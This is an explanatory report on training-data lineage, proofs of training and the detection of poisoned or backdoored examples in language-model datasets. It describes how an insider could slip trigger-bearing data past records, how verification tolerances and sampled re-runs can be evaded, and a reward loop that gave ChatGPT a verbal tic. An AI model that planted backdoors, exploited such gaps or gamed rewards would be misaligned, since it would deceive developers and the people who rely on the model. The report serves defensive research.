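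A harmless case at OpenAI shows why records should include the prompt as well as the model. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and a reward meant for good answers in that style accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a verbal tic, and outputs containing the tic can become examples for later fine-tuning. To break such a loop, an engineer would want to pull out every example written under the Nerdy prompt. If the records listed only the model, a search would also return the other 97.5% of responses.

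The record may also stop at a model that generated the training data. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail* that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources. A company can log that a commercial model wrote its examples and still not know what data that model was trained on.

### Per dataset, per file or per document

A lineage record can have one entry per dataset, per file or per document. In the supplier's delivery, each document is one question-and-answer pair.

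| Level | What the company stores | Main cost | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, version, supplier and the runs that used it | A few lines per dataset | Which models used this delivery? | Which copy of the filtered file did the run read? |
| File | A hash of each file and the job that produced it | Logging every job | Which copy of the filtered file did the run read? | Did a particular pair survive the filter? |
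| Document | An identifier and source for each pair, and what each step did to it | Changes to every processing step, slower processing and more storage | Which models trained on pairs from team B? | Which of team B's pairs are poisoned? |

Xue tested how much the extra detail helps when removing one person's contributions from a dataset of 10,000 Chinese Wikipedia pages. The per-document record identified the 99 pages that one editor had worked on. With only a dataset-level record, removing that editor's work would have meant discarding all 10,000 pages, 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 79.5% of the pages, the factor was only 1.3. Similarly, if team B wrote 5,000 of the supplier's 50,000 pairs, a per-document record would let the company discard only those 5,000 instead of the whole delivery.

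Each Wikipedia page was its own file, so a per-file record would have worked just as well in that test. Xue also tested the source code of the Linux operating system. Removing the contributions of its creator, Linus Torvalds, file by file would have deleted nine times as many lines as necessary in a set of 1,000 heavily edited files, but only 1.3 times as many across all 44,222 files. The second figure may make per-file records look better than they are, because Xue had line-by-line authorship only for the 1,000 heavily edited files.

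The overhead varied with the material. On the largest Wikipedia set, about 712 million tokens, tracking slowed Datatrove by 2.1% and a second library, Hugging Face Datasets, by 4.0%. Storage grew by 23%. The slowdown in Datatrove reached 19% on smaller Wikipedia sets and 41% on Linux code, because small files process quickly and tracking takes up more of the total time. Pre-training uses far more data. Hohensinner and colleagues put the public FineWeb dataset at up to 15 trillion tokens, about 21,000 times Xue's largest set. If storage again grew by 23%, the record would take up roughly 7 terabytes at two bytes per token. That would be a small expense next to a training run of that size, but the slowdown at that scale is unknown.

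Some systems track units smaller than a document. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) tracks individual values within a record without the high overhead of logging each one separately. For preference data, this could show which step set or switched a label.

A company has to choose its level in advance, since Xue concedes that users cannot add provenance to an existing dataset. They can try to repair links that later edits have broken. Xue's software first looks for rows that have not changed, then matches each remaining row to the most similar old one and copies that row's source. Xue reports that this recovers 96–98% of rows. However, in the test with 100,000 rows, Xue edited 10%, deleted 5% and added about 5,000 new ones, and the software flagged only 1,827 rows as new. Roughly 3,000 new rows therefore appear to have received the source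 of an old row that they merely resembled. An attacker who added poisoned rows similar to clean ones could benefit from the same mistake.

### Following a file forward and a model back

Suppose the filter reduces the 50,000 pairs to 48,000. The company mixes them with two other datasets and uses the result to fine-tune a base model into an assistant. It then fine-tunes the assistant to make a version for legal work, and has the assistant write 200,000 examples to train a smaller, cheaper model.

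A year later the supplier discovers the saboteur and warns its customers. The company starts at the delivered file and follows the arrows in reverse, through the filtered file and the mixed dataset to the assistant. From there one path leads to the legal version and another through the synthetic examples to the small model. The company therefore has three models to examine, including the small one, which never trained on the supplier's file. If the record did not show which model wrote the synthetic examples, the company would wrongly clear the small model. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a main use of such records after an attack is to identify quickly which models need analysis and retraining.

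A per-document record could shorten the list of suspect models. If it shows that the filter dropped every pair from team B, and the saboteur worked for team B, then the planted pairs never reached the assistant. A per-file record would leave all three models under suspicion.

Now suppose nobody knows about the saboteur, and a customer discovers the trigger by accident while using the small model. The company follows the arrows back from that model to the synthetic examples, the assistant, the mixed dataset and the suppliers of all three datasets. It also reaches the base model, whose maker may not disclose any sources. The company now has a list of places where the problem could have started. To choose between them, the engineers could search the stored files for the trigger phrase or use data attribution.

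Lineage shows where data came from but doesn't show whether it is harmful. If the saboteur had written 250 honest pairs instead, the graph would have the same points and arrows. The record becomes useful against poisoning once somebody has found a bad source, row or behaviour to trace from.

### How poor the records are

Public records mostly lack the detail needed for either search. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first large audit, traced 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. The team, which included legal experts, searched papers, code repositories and hosting sites for each dataset's text sources, creators and licence. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, were missing. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% were in a different category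 of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and many were more permissive.

The licence is one of the few parts of a dataset's record that people have a legal reason to get right, so the less consequential parts are unlikely to be more accurate. A wrong licence does not itself make a dataset dangerous. The audit also reduced the share of missing licences from over 72% to 30%, which shows that much of the information existed but had been separated from the data as people copied and repackaged it. The initiative has since extended its audits to speech and video.

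More recent counts also cover models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the listings of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named the model they were built on. Many of the models are abandoned experiments, and only 7.7% had received at least one "like". Counting downloads gives less weight to unused models, but this measure also shows limited disclosure. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclosed their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

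Popular datasets are better documented than popular models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,433 dataset descriptions in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Documentation can still be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two safety datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their own methods sections contradicted this.

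The largest developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major AI companies, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. The index measures what companies publish, and a company that publishes nothing may still keep a good internal record. That record would help the company find its own affected models, but it would not help customers or anyone else who builds on those models.

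### Rebuilding the ancestry from documentation

Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a lineage record that nobody kept. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this for post-training datasets by using language models to read the documentation. They started with 83 widely used datasets on Hugging Face and worked backwards to their sources. For each dataset, one model read the description and looked for linked papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other models fetched and condensed that material and extracted the sources, with instructions to ignore any dataset mentioned only as a test or a comparison.

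Each link had a type, such as a direct copy or new answers to old questions, along with a confidence rating and supporting evidence. Another model merged duplicates, matched informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and removed links in which the source was newer than the dataset. The system then repeated the process on each source until it found no earlier one or reached a dataset from before 2020. People reviewed the low-confidence links.

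The result was a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the longest ancestries of the four subject areas, averaging 2.9 generations compared with 1.1 for general datasets, and one dataset reached a depth of nine. The graph also showed that the builders of open-instruct-v1 had included one dataset both directly and through a larger one that contained it, so 46% of the rows in open-instruct-v1 were exact duplicates. Any poisoned row in the shared part would also have appeared twice.

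Li and colleagues also traced how test questions leak into training data. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. Its builders did not include Omni-MATH explicitly, but they used two other datasets that contained 79% and 58% of the problems. Nobody meant to cause harm, but the leak is a good stand-in for poison because the unwanted text passed through two generations of datasets.

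In that case, exact matching confirmed that the text had travelled along the path. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Li and colleagues trace another test, TheoremQA, through four intermediate datasets to ScaleDiff-Math, but report no matching problems in that final dataset. The datasets' builders may have dropped the problems, or reworded them so that exact matching would miss them. Lineage can reveal a connection even after rewording, but not how much of the original remains.

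Li and colleagues don't report what share of the 971 links are wrong or what share of real links are missing. When a description is vague, the system infers the type of link or records it as a direct copy. The results contain at least one clear mistake, dating FineWeb to September 2021 although Hugging Face released it in 2024. Because the system removes sources newer than the dataset, an error like this could delete real links.

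A larger weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method cannot recover sources that a dataset's makers forgot to report or hid. It works best for popular datasets with honest and detailed documentation. For the delivery of 50,000 pairs, it could find the question set the supplier says it used, but not the 250 pairs the saboteur secretly added.

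## Can anyone prove the record is complete?

A lineage record can be accurate in every line and still leave something out. Suppose the saboteur works for the company instead of the supplier, and slips an extra file of 250 pairs into the fine-tuning run. The log lists the three datasets the company approved, with the right hashes, filters and seeds, and the run did use all three. An engineer who checks every entry will find nothing wrong, because the extra file has no entry. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists untracked data of this kind as one way for an insider to plant a secret loyalty in future models.

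Signing the log doesn't prove that it is complete. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes what a thorough signed claim about training would contain, including hashes of the datasets, the code version, the random seeds and a hash of the finished model. Developers rarely tie such claims to the model file, and when they do, the signature shows only that someone says these inputs produced this model.

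Proving that a file went into a run is much easier than proving that nothing else did. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they haven't, so a verifier (a regulator, a customer or the company's own security team) can test for a file it has, but not for one it has never seen. To show that the record is complete, the developer has to account for every change to the parameters from the first step to the last. An account that starts partway through is not enough because, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, a developer could train on private data first and on the declared data afterwards.

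### Committing to the data first

A commitment is a hash, or a similar fingerprint, that the developer hands over early so that it cannot change its story later. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, make the training run itself depend on the commitment. They use the term proof of training data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In theirs, the developer computes a hash $h_i$ for each of the $N$ examples, joins the hashes end to end with a short random number $r$, and hashes the result:

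$$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_N \,\|\, r)$$

The seed $s$ then determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples, which blocks two known forgeries. A developer cannot pass off a secretly trained model as a random starting point, because the verifier can recompute the starting parameters from the seed. The developer also cannot invent harmless-looking examples that would push the parameters towards a model it already has. Designing them requires knowing the parameters at the moment each example comes up, but changing one character of one example reshuffles the whole order.

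The commitment does not stop an engineer from mixing undeclared data into the batches. It also requires the developer to have the data before training begins, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples during training.

### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can check for undeclared data by repeating part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the parameters) during training. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the first on the data listed in the log, and checks whether the result matches the second. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that in an earlier scheme of this kind, proof-of-learning, attackers could forge a passing log with less work than honest training required.

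Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheap test to apply everywhere. For a passage $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measured

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

where loss is the model's prediction error. In an honest run, $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the passage, then slowly fades. They trained GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. By sampling 1% of the passages, they could tell a segment with 5% of its data missing from a complete one.

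This test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't have the added passages to try. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment as web text, or 5% more as computer code, the parameters moved unusually far, and re-running the segment gave a visibly different result. But 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.05% of a segment, a hundredth of the smallest addition they tried. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

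*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gets much closer by logging every update. Each record holds a hash of the batch and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. The "after" fingerprint must match the "before" fingerprint in the next record, so an unrecorded update between them breaks the chain. To make the fingerprint quickly, the software multiplies each block of parameters by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that any change the fingerprint misses must alter many parameters at once. In their tests on a 100-million-parameter model, even an attack designed to evade the fingerprint could not meaningfully change the model's answers without being detected.

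That leaves records that misdescribe their own batch. To catch these, the software re-runs a random 1% of updates. If undeclared data affects $k$ updates, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^k$$

The chance of detection is 92% if the saboteur's 250 pairs go into 250 different batches, but only 1% if they all go into one. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when there is enough undeclared data to poison a model, but they spread that data evenly. It isn't clear that a backdoor trained in just one or two updates would last. For a short fine-tuning run, a company could avoid this uncertainty by re-running every update, which would roughly double the computing required.

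The weak point is the program that writes the records. It runs on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot forge or alter it. They scramble its code to make tampering difficult, but an insider who controls the machine has plenty of time to study the code. Their formal proof of security relies on a slower cryptographic method that the fast version leaves out.

### Why two honest runs differ

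Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. A training step adds up a huge number of values, and different chips add them in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of steps, so even a verifier who repeats a segment of training correctly will not get exactly the same parameters. The verifier therefore has to accept some difference, and an attacker can make changes small enough to fall within that tolerance.

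Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much room this leaves an attacker. In their setup, a customer pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model, and a committee re-runs random parts of the job. The attacker pushed the updates towards chosen wrong answers as far as the tolerance allowed. A test based on the overall distance between parameters let every attack through on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-4B, with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. Their own test stopped all of them. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each parameter, and sets the tolerance from honest runs on ten types of chip.

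However, they re-ran only a sample of the intervals and rely on a deposit to deter cheating. If the committee checks 5% of intervals and the attack sits in one of them, the provider has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Ignoring false alarms and any savings from skipped work, their formula then requires the deposit plus the fee to exceed 19 times what the attack is worth to the provider. This could deter a provider that wants to save on computing, but it would hardly deter a rogue employee, who loses nothing when the provider forfeits the deposit.

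With deterministic training, the same code, data and seeds would give exactly the same parameters. The verifier could then compare hashes without allowing any tolerance, and could regenerate any checkpoint that wasn't stored. If a full re-run on the declared data produced the same hash, the developer would be unlikely to have trained on a hidden file. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on deterministic training for this reason. But forcing chips to calculate in a fixed order adds computation. In Su and colleagues' comparison, a deterministic method added 4.75 times as much as theirs did. A full re-run also takes as much computation as the original training. Choi and colleagues observe that a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

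### How much there is to store

According to Banerjee and Aarne, a comprehensive audit trail requires a snapshot at every training step. For a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one snapshot takes 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps take 200 petabytes. To resume training from a snapshot, the verifier may also need the optimiser's state, the running averages that set the size of each adjustment. Storing two averages per parameter, at 4 bytes each, would bring the total to 1 exabyte.

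A list of the training documents is tiny by comparison. Banerjee and Aarne use 100 trillion tokens as an example of a frontier model's training set. At 1,150 tokens per document, that is about 87 billion documents. An 8-byte identifier for each would take about 0.7 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive, so storage is no reason for a company not to keep the list. But the list is only the company's claim about what it used, and a verifier needs some of the snapshots to test that claim against the model.

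Most recent schemes try to store fewer checkpoints. *SciCheck* stores one hash for all the checkpoints in an epoch (a pass through the dataset), then keeps only the segments that the verifier draws for checking. This helps less with pre-training, which may consist of a single pass. Su and colleagues kept a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which cut their storage by a factor of 1,996. For the trillion-parameter model, the same saving would reduce the stored parameters from 200 petabytes to about 100 terabytes, but re-running a single interval would take 2% as much compute as the whole training run.

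### Chips that sign what they ran

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement of which code it loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If that code hashes every batch it reads, the developer gets a record of the inputs without anyone repeating the training.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe this approach as fast, but it requires trust in the chip's maker and in the protected environment. According to Su and colleagues, AI programs in such hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the host machine. Malicious code inside the approved job would also come with a valid attestation, as it did with the TanStack packages. The protection has to cover every machine used from the starting parameters to the finished model.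 Otherwise, an insider could take the model out, train it on the extra file and put it back.

### Proving every step mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. For training, the developer commits to the data and the parameters, rewrites each update as a long set of equations, and proves that it knows values that satisfy them. The verifier needs neither the data nor the developer's hardware. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits the trainer to its data before the run starts, and Xia and colleagues report that its single-step proofs can be combined into one certificate for the whole run. A run that used an undeclared file would then have no valid certificate.

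Much of the computation in a proof goes into accounting for every intermediate number. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. On models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, a proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slowest rate, 249 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps would need about 69 hours of proving, which a company might accept for a sensitive model.

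Among the models compared in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest for which anyone had proved full training steps is an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Each step took 882 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, for a model about a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter one. The paper's own system handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, but despite its name it proves how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses, rather than how the model was trained. A backdoored model could get an excellent score as long as that text did not contain the trigger.

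These proofs could also help after an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data led to the committed parameters. Auditors can later ask about either, for instance whether the data contains a newly discovered trigger phrase, and get a proven answer without seeing the data.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Added cost | Largest model tested |
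|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment before training | The developer chose the declared data before the run | The hash function | One hash per example | Cost does not depend on model size |
| Memorisation tests and re-runs (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data went in, with no large additions | Its own hardware; the developer must trust it with the data | 1.3% of training compute, plus re-runs | 124 million parameters for the attacks, 1 billion for the memorisation effect |
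| Log of every update (Liu and Sharma) | Probably no undeclared updates | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion |
| Re-runs with a tolerance (Su and colleagues) | Sampled intervals match the declared training closely | A majority of the committee | 14.3% more computation | 4 billion, training only part of the model |
| Attested hardware | Known code ran on recorded inputs | The chip's maker and design | Low, according to Xia and colleagues | No comparable test |
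| Cryptographic proof | Each update follows from the committed data | The mathematics and the software | About 1,000 times the step, for LoRA | 13 billion for LoRA, 10.1 million for full training |

None of these methods could yet certify the pre-training of a frontier model. Certifying fine-tuning is feasible, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's base model can account only for the training it did itself.

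### A test for the owner of a dataset

Someone outside the company cannot ask for checkpoints or proofs, but the publisher of a dataset can mark it before release and later test whether a model trained on it. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) does this with a harmless form of data poisoning. The publisher picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds passages to the dataset that teach a model to link the two. Neither secret appears in the dataset, so a developer cannot hide the evidence by stopping the model from repeating its training text.

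The guarantee comes from the random choice of the response. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, a model that never trained on the dataset has a chance of $\ell/V$ of including a given secret token among its top $\ell$ predictions. The chance of getting all $n$ tokens right is

$$P = \left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^n$$

The experiments used 49,136 tokens, so a one-token secret has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of appearing in a model's top 20 predictions by luck. The chance that four such secrets all appear is about 1 in 36 trillion. The owner can therefore decide in advance what risk of a false accusation to accept. The test needs only a model's top predictions, which some commercial services provide.

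Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data in which marked passages made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. For the largest model, the probability of such a strong result without training on the marked data was about $10^{-55}$. A common test that looks for signs of memorisation in ordinary training text gave a probability of only 0.025 for a model of the same size, and it needed more access. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not weaken the mark.

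A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the marked passages, though possibly from someone else's copy of them. If the developer's record doesn't list the dataset, the record is probably incomplete. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the marked passages look odd enough that a quality filter could remove them, and the developer may have trained on the rest of the dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues also note that owners cannot protect datasets they have already published, and that the exact guarantee holds only if the owner knows how the model splits text into tokens. When they used a different tokeniser, 59% of the secret tokens were still among the model's top 20 predictions, but the formula no longer gave a reliable probability.

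## How are poisoned examples found in a dataset?

Even a complete and proven record of the training data would show only that the supplier's file went into the model. Someone has to examine the examples to learn whether the file contains poison. A few people could read 50,000 pairs in several weeks, but a pre-training corpus is too large for people to read, so a program has to pick out the suspicious documents.

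Every detector relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones. The assumption may be that their text is odd, that a model represents them differently, that they affect training differently, or that a careful reader would object to them. Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the true-positive rate, which is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean examples it flags.

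### Odd words and unlikely text

Many experimental backdoors use a rare string as the trigger. A word-frequency filter can reveal such a string by comparing how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset that the developer trusts. If the supplier's trigger phrase contained a made-up word, that word would appear 250 times in the delivery and probably never in the reference.

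In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) flagged examples by the ratio of the two counts. They set the cutoff so that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of a clean dataset, and confirmed that it stopped standard poisoning attacks. The filter would be less useful against a phrase made of ordinary words in an odd order, unless it also counted phrases.

Other filters use perplexity, on the assumption that a planted trigger makes a text harder to predict. One of them, ONION, deletes words whose removal makes the text noticeably more predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger, each of which made the poisoned Llama-2-7B model end its answer with a malicious link. The attack still worked more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 combinations. One trigger was a biblical prose style, which has no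 single odd word to delete, and that attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on every dataset. ONION also damaged ordinary text, and on one dataset the model's accuracy fell from 39% to 26%.

Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the quality filters developers already run on pre-training datasets also remove poison. Text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty documents for crawlers, had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's real web pages (31 against 42), so a perplexity filter would be more likely to keep the poison than the real pages. Most of the removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often than poison. A filter for code reduced the share of faulty files only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

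Page format had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a web page that feeds nonsense to crawlers and changed one property at a time. They found that 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's pipeline when each paragraph ended with a full stop, compared with 16.4% without the full stops.

They also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, alongside the clean originals. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in one case the poisoned version survived more often. Graf and colleagues saw a similar pattern with web comments. Pages with planted comments passed curation 5.5% of the time and pages with natural ones 7.2%, a difference they did not consider significant.

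More elaborate anomaly detectors learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever departs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean mathematics examples, with the cutoff set to flag 2% of the data. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, while flagging 2% at random would have caught about two. The poisoned examples were ordinary question-and-answer pairs on the same subject as the clean ones, so their wording was not anomalous.

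### Spectral signatures

When a neural network processes an input, each layer turns it into a list of numbers. The list from a late layer, called a representation, reflects the features the model has learned to detect in the input. Much of the detection research from 2018 to 2022 used these representations, mainly in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed set.

The best-known method comes from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They assumed that a trigger is such a reliable clue to the label that training makes the model respond to it strongly. A picture of a plane with a planted pixel and the label "bird" should then have a representation some distance from those of real birds. The method looks for that distance as follows:

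1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all $n$ examples with one label, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of each, and subtract their average $\hat{R}$. This centres the data on zero.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred representations vary most. (Mathematically, $v$ is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.)
4. Score each example by its squared projection, which is how far it lies from the average along that direction, squared:

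$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected. Repeat for every label and retrain from scratch.

Suppose each representation is a single number, so there is only one direction. Of 100 examples, 95 are clean and have the value 0, and 5 are poisoned and have the value 10. The mean is 0.5, so each clean example scores $(0 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$ and each poisoned one scores $(10 - 0.5)^2 = 90.25$. Removing the seven highest-scoring examples removes all five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

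Real clean examples also differ from one another. If they follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the poison moves from 10 to 1, the mean is about 0.05 and a poisoned example scores $(1 - 0.05)^2 \approx 0.90$. A clean example at 2 scores 3.80. About a third of the clean examples score higher than the poison, so removing the top seven would remove only clean data.

With more dimensions, the method can miss poisoned examples even when they are far from the clean ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and lies at distance $\Delta$ from the rest, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between the two groups. For 5% at distance 10, that is 4.75, on top of the clean data's variance of 1. If the clean examples have a variance of 9 in some other direction, perhaps because half concern cooking and half concern tax,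 the method uses that direction instead, so it ranks the examples by subject and misses the poison.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method reliably separates the groups when

$$\Delta^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At 5% poison, the gap has to be about 11 standard deviations. At the supplier's 0.5%, it has to be about 35. The proof allows for any shape of data, so a smaller gap is often enough in practice, but the formula shows that rare poison has to stand out more.

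The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. Each test added 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a false label. In the highlighted results, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of marked test images before removal. Removal left 0 to 57 poisoned images, and after retraining the backdoor's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a clean model. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

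*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gives a real example of the small gap. Its poisoned images had no visible trigger, and their representations barely differed from those of clean images. In each test, the defence was given the label to examine and flagged 135 of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned before any flagging took place. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half in one. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 17, so the poisoned images were presumably closer to the middle than the clean ones.

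### Splitting the data into groups

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples as a separate group among the examples that share a label. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that a model gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should show in its last hidden layer. They took that layer's representations of the examples with one label, reduced each to ten numbers, and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.

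In one test, positive film reviews were given the signature "travelerthehorse" and labelled negative. The method separated them from the real negative reviews without an error. The common words in the smaller group included the signature along with "good" and "fun", so a human reviewer would have seen what had happened. The results on handwritten digits and road signs were also nearly perfect, but in all these tests at least 10% of the examples with the affected label were poisoned.

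K-means always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so Chen and colleagues needed a second test to decide whether the smaller group was suspicious. The most reliable one was to retrain the model without that group and have the new model label it. That model mostly gave clean examples their original label, but it labelled poisoned reviews as positive. The grouping can also fail. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

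These methods need some adaptation to work on language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) could apply the original procedure to models of program code because its training examples still had labels. Assistant training data usually has no labels, so Draganov and colleagues used a separate, ready-made model to turn each request and reply into a list of numbers, then ran spectral signatures, activation clustering and two related methods on the lists. This takes little compute, but the ready-made model was never trained on the trigger, so it probably lacks the amplification that made the 2018 results so good.

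Zhao and colleagues compared two newer clustering methods on Llama-2-7B with 10% of the data poisoned. CUBE, which groups examples by their representations, flagged at least 98% of the poisoned examples but also many clean ones. On one dataset, roughly four in five of the examples it flagged were clean. GraCeFul groups examples by their gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's parameters. It flagged between 88.5% and 100% of the poisoned examples and almost no clean ones.

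Then they removed the poison and ran the methods on clean data. GraCeFul discarded 21% of the examples on average, and CUBE discarded 27%. GraCeFul discarded 48% of the WebQA dataset, where it had raised almost no false alarms when poison was present. A company that buys mostly unpoisoned datasets would run into this problem far more often than it would face an attack.

Clustering also gets worse as poison becomes rarer. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) tested clustering on 10,000 translation examples and found that false positives rose considerably as the poisoned share fell from 5% to 1%. Its proposed method first compares each example with a reference, then clusters only the suspicious ones by their wording. Comparison alone flagged too many clean examples, but the two steps together remained effective at 1%. Clustering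 fewer examples also saves memory, because clustering's memory use grows faster than the dataset.

### How the model learns an example

A trigger that always leads to the same answer is easy to learn, so models tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) used this to train clean image classifiers on poisoned data, treating examples whose loss fell unusually fast as suspect. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences on image classifiers, confirmed that this usually happens but found a weaker effect when less of the data was poisoned. In some cases with a simple visible trigger, the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones, even though the backdoor worked well.

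Measuring how fast a model learns an example requires showing it the example more than once. Fine-tuning often does this, but pre-training may use most documents only once. Some clean text, such as a licence notice that appears on thousands of pages, is also easy to learn and could cause false alarms.

GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, needs only one look at each example. It computes the gradient for the model's final layer, which turns internal representations into predictions of the next token. That gradient is a large table of numbers, and a mathematical procedure can break it down into simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_k$. The method keeps the 16 strongest, works out each one's share of the total, $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$, and measures how evenly the strength is spread:

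$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 if one pattern has all the strength, 0.25 if two share it equally, and 1 if all 16 do. Zhao and colleagues assume that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, which concentrates the change in a few patterns, while a poisoned example also has to teach the trigger, which spreads the change across more of them. The software plots all the scores and puts the cutoff in the dip between the low and high groups, or at a preset 0.7 if there is no clear dip.

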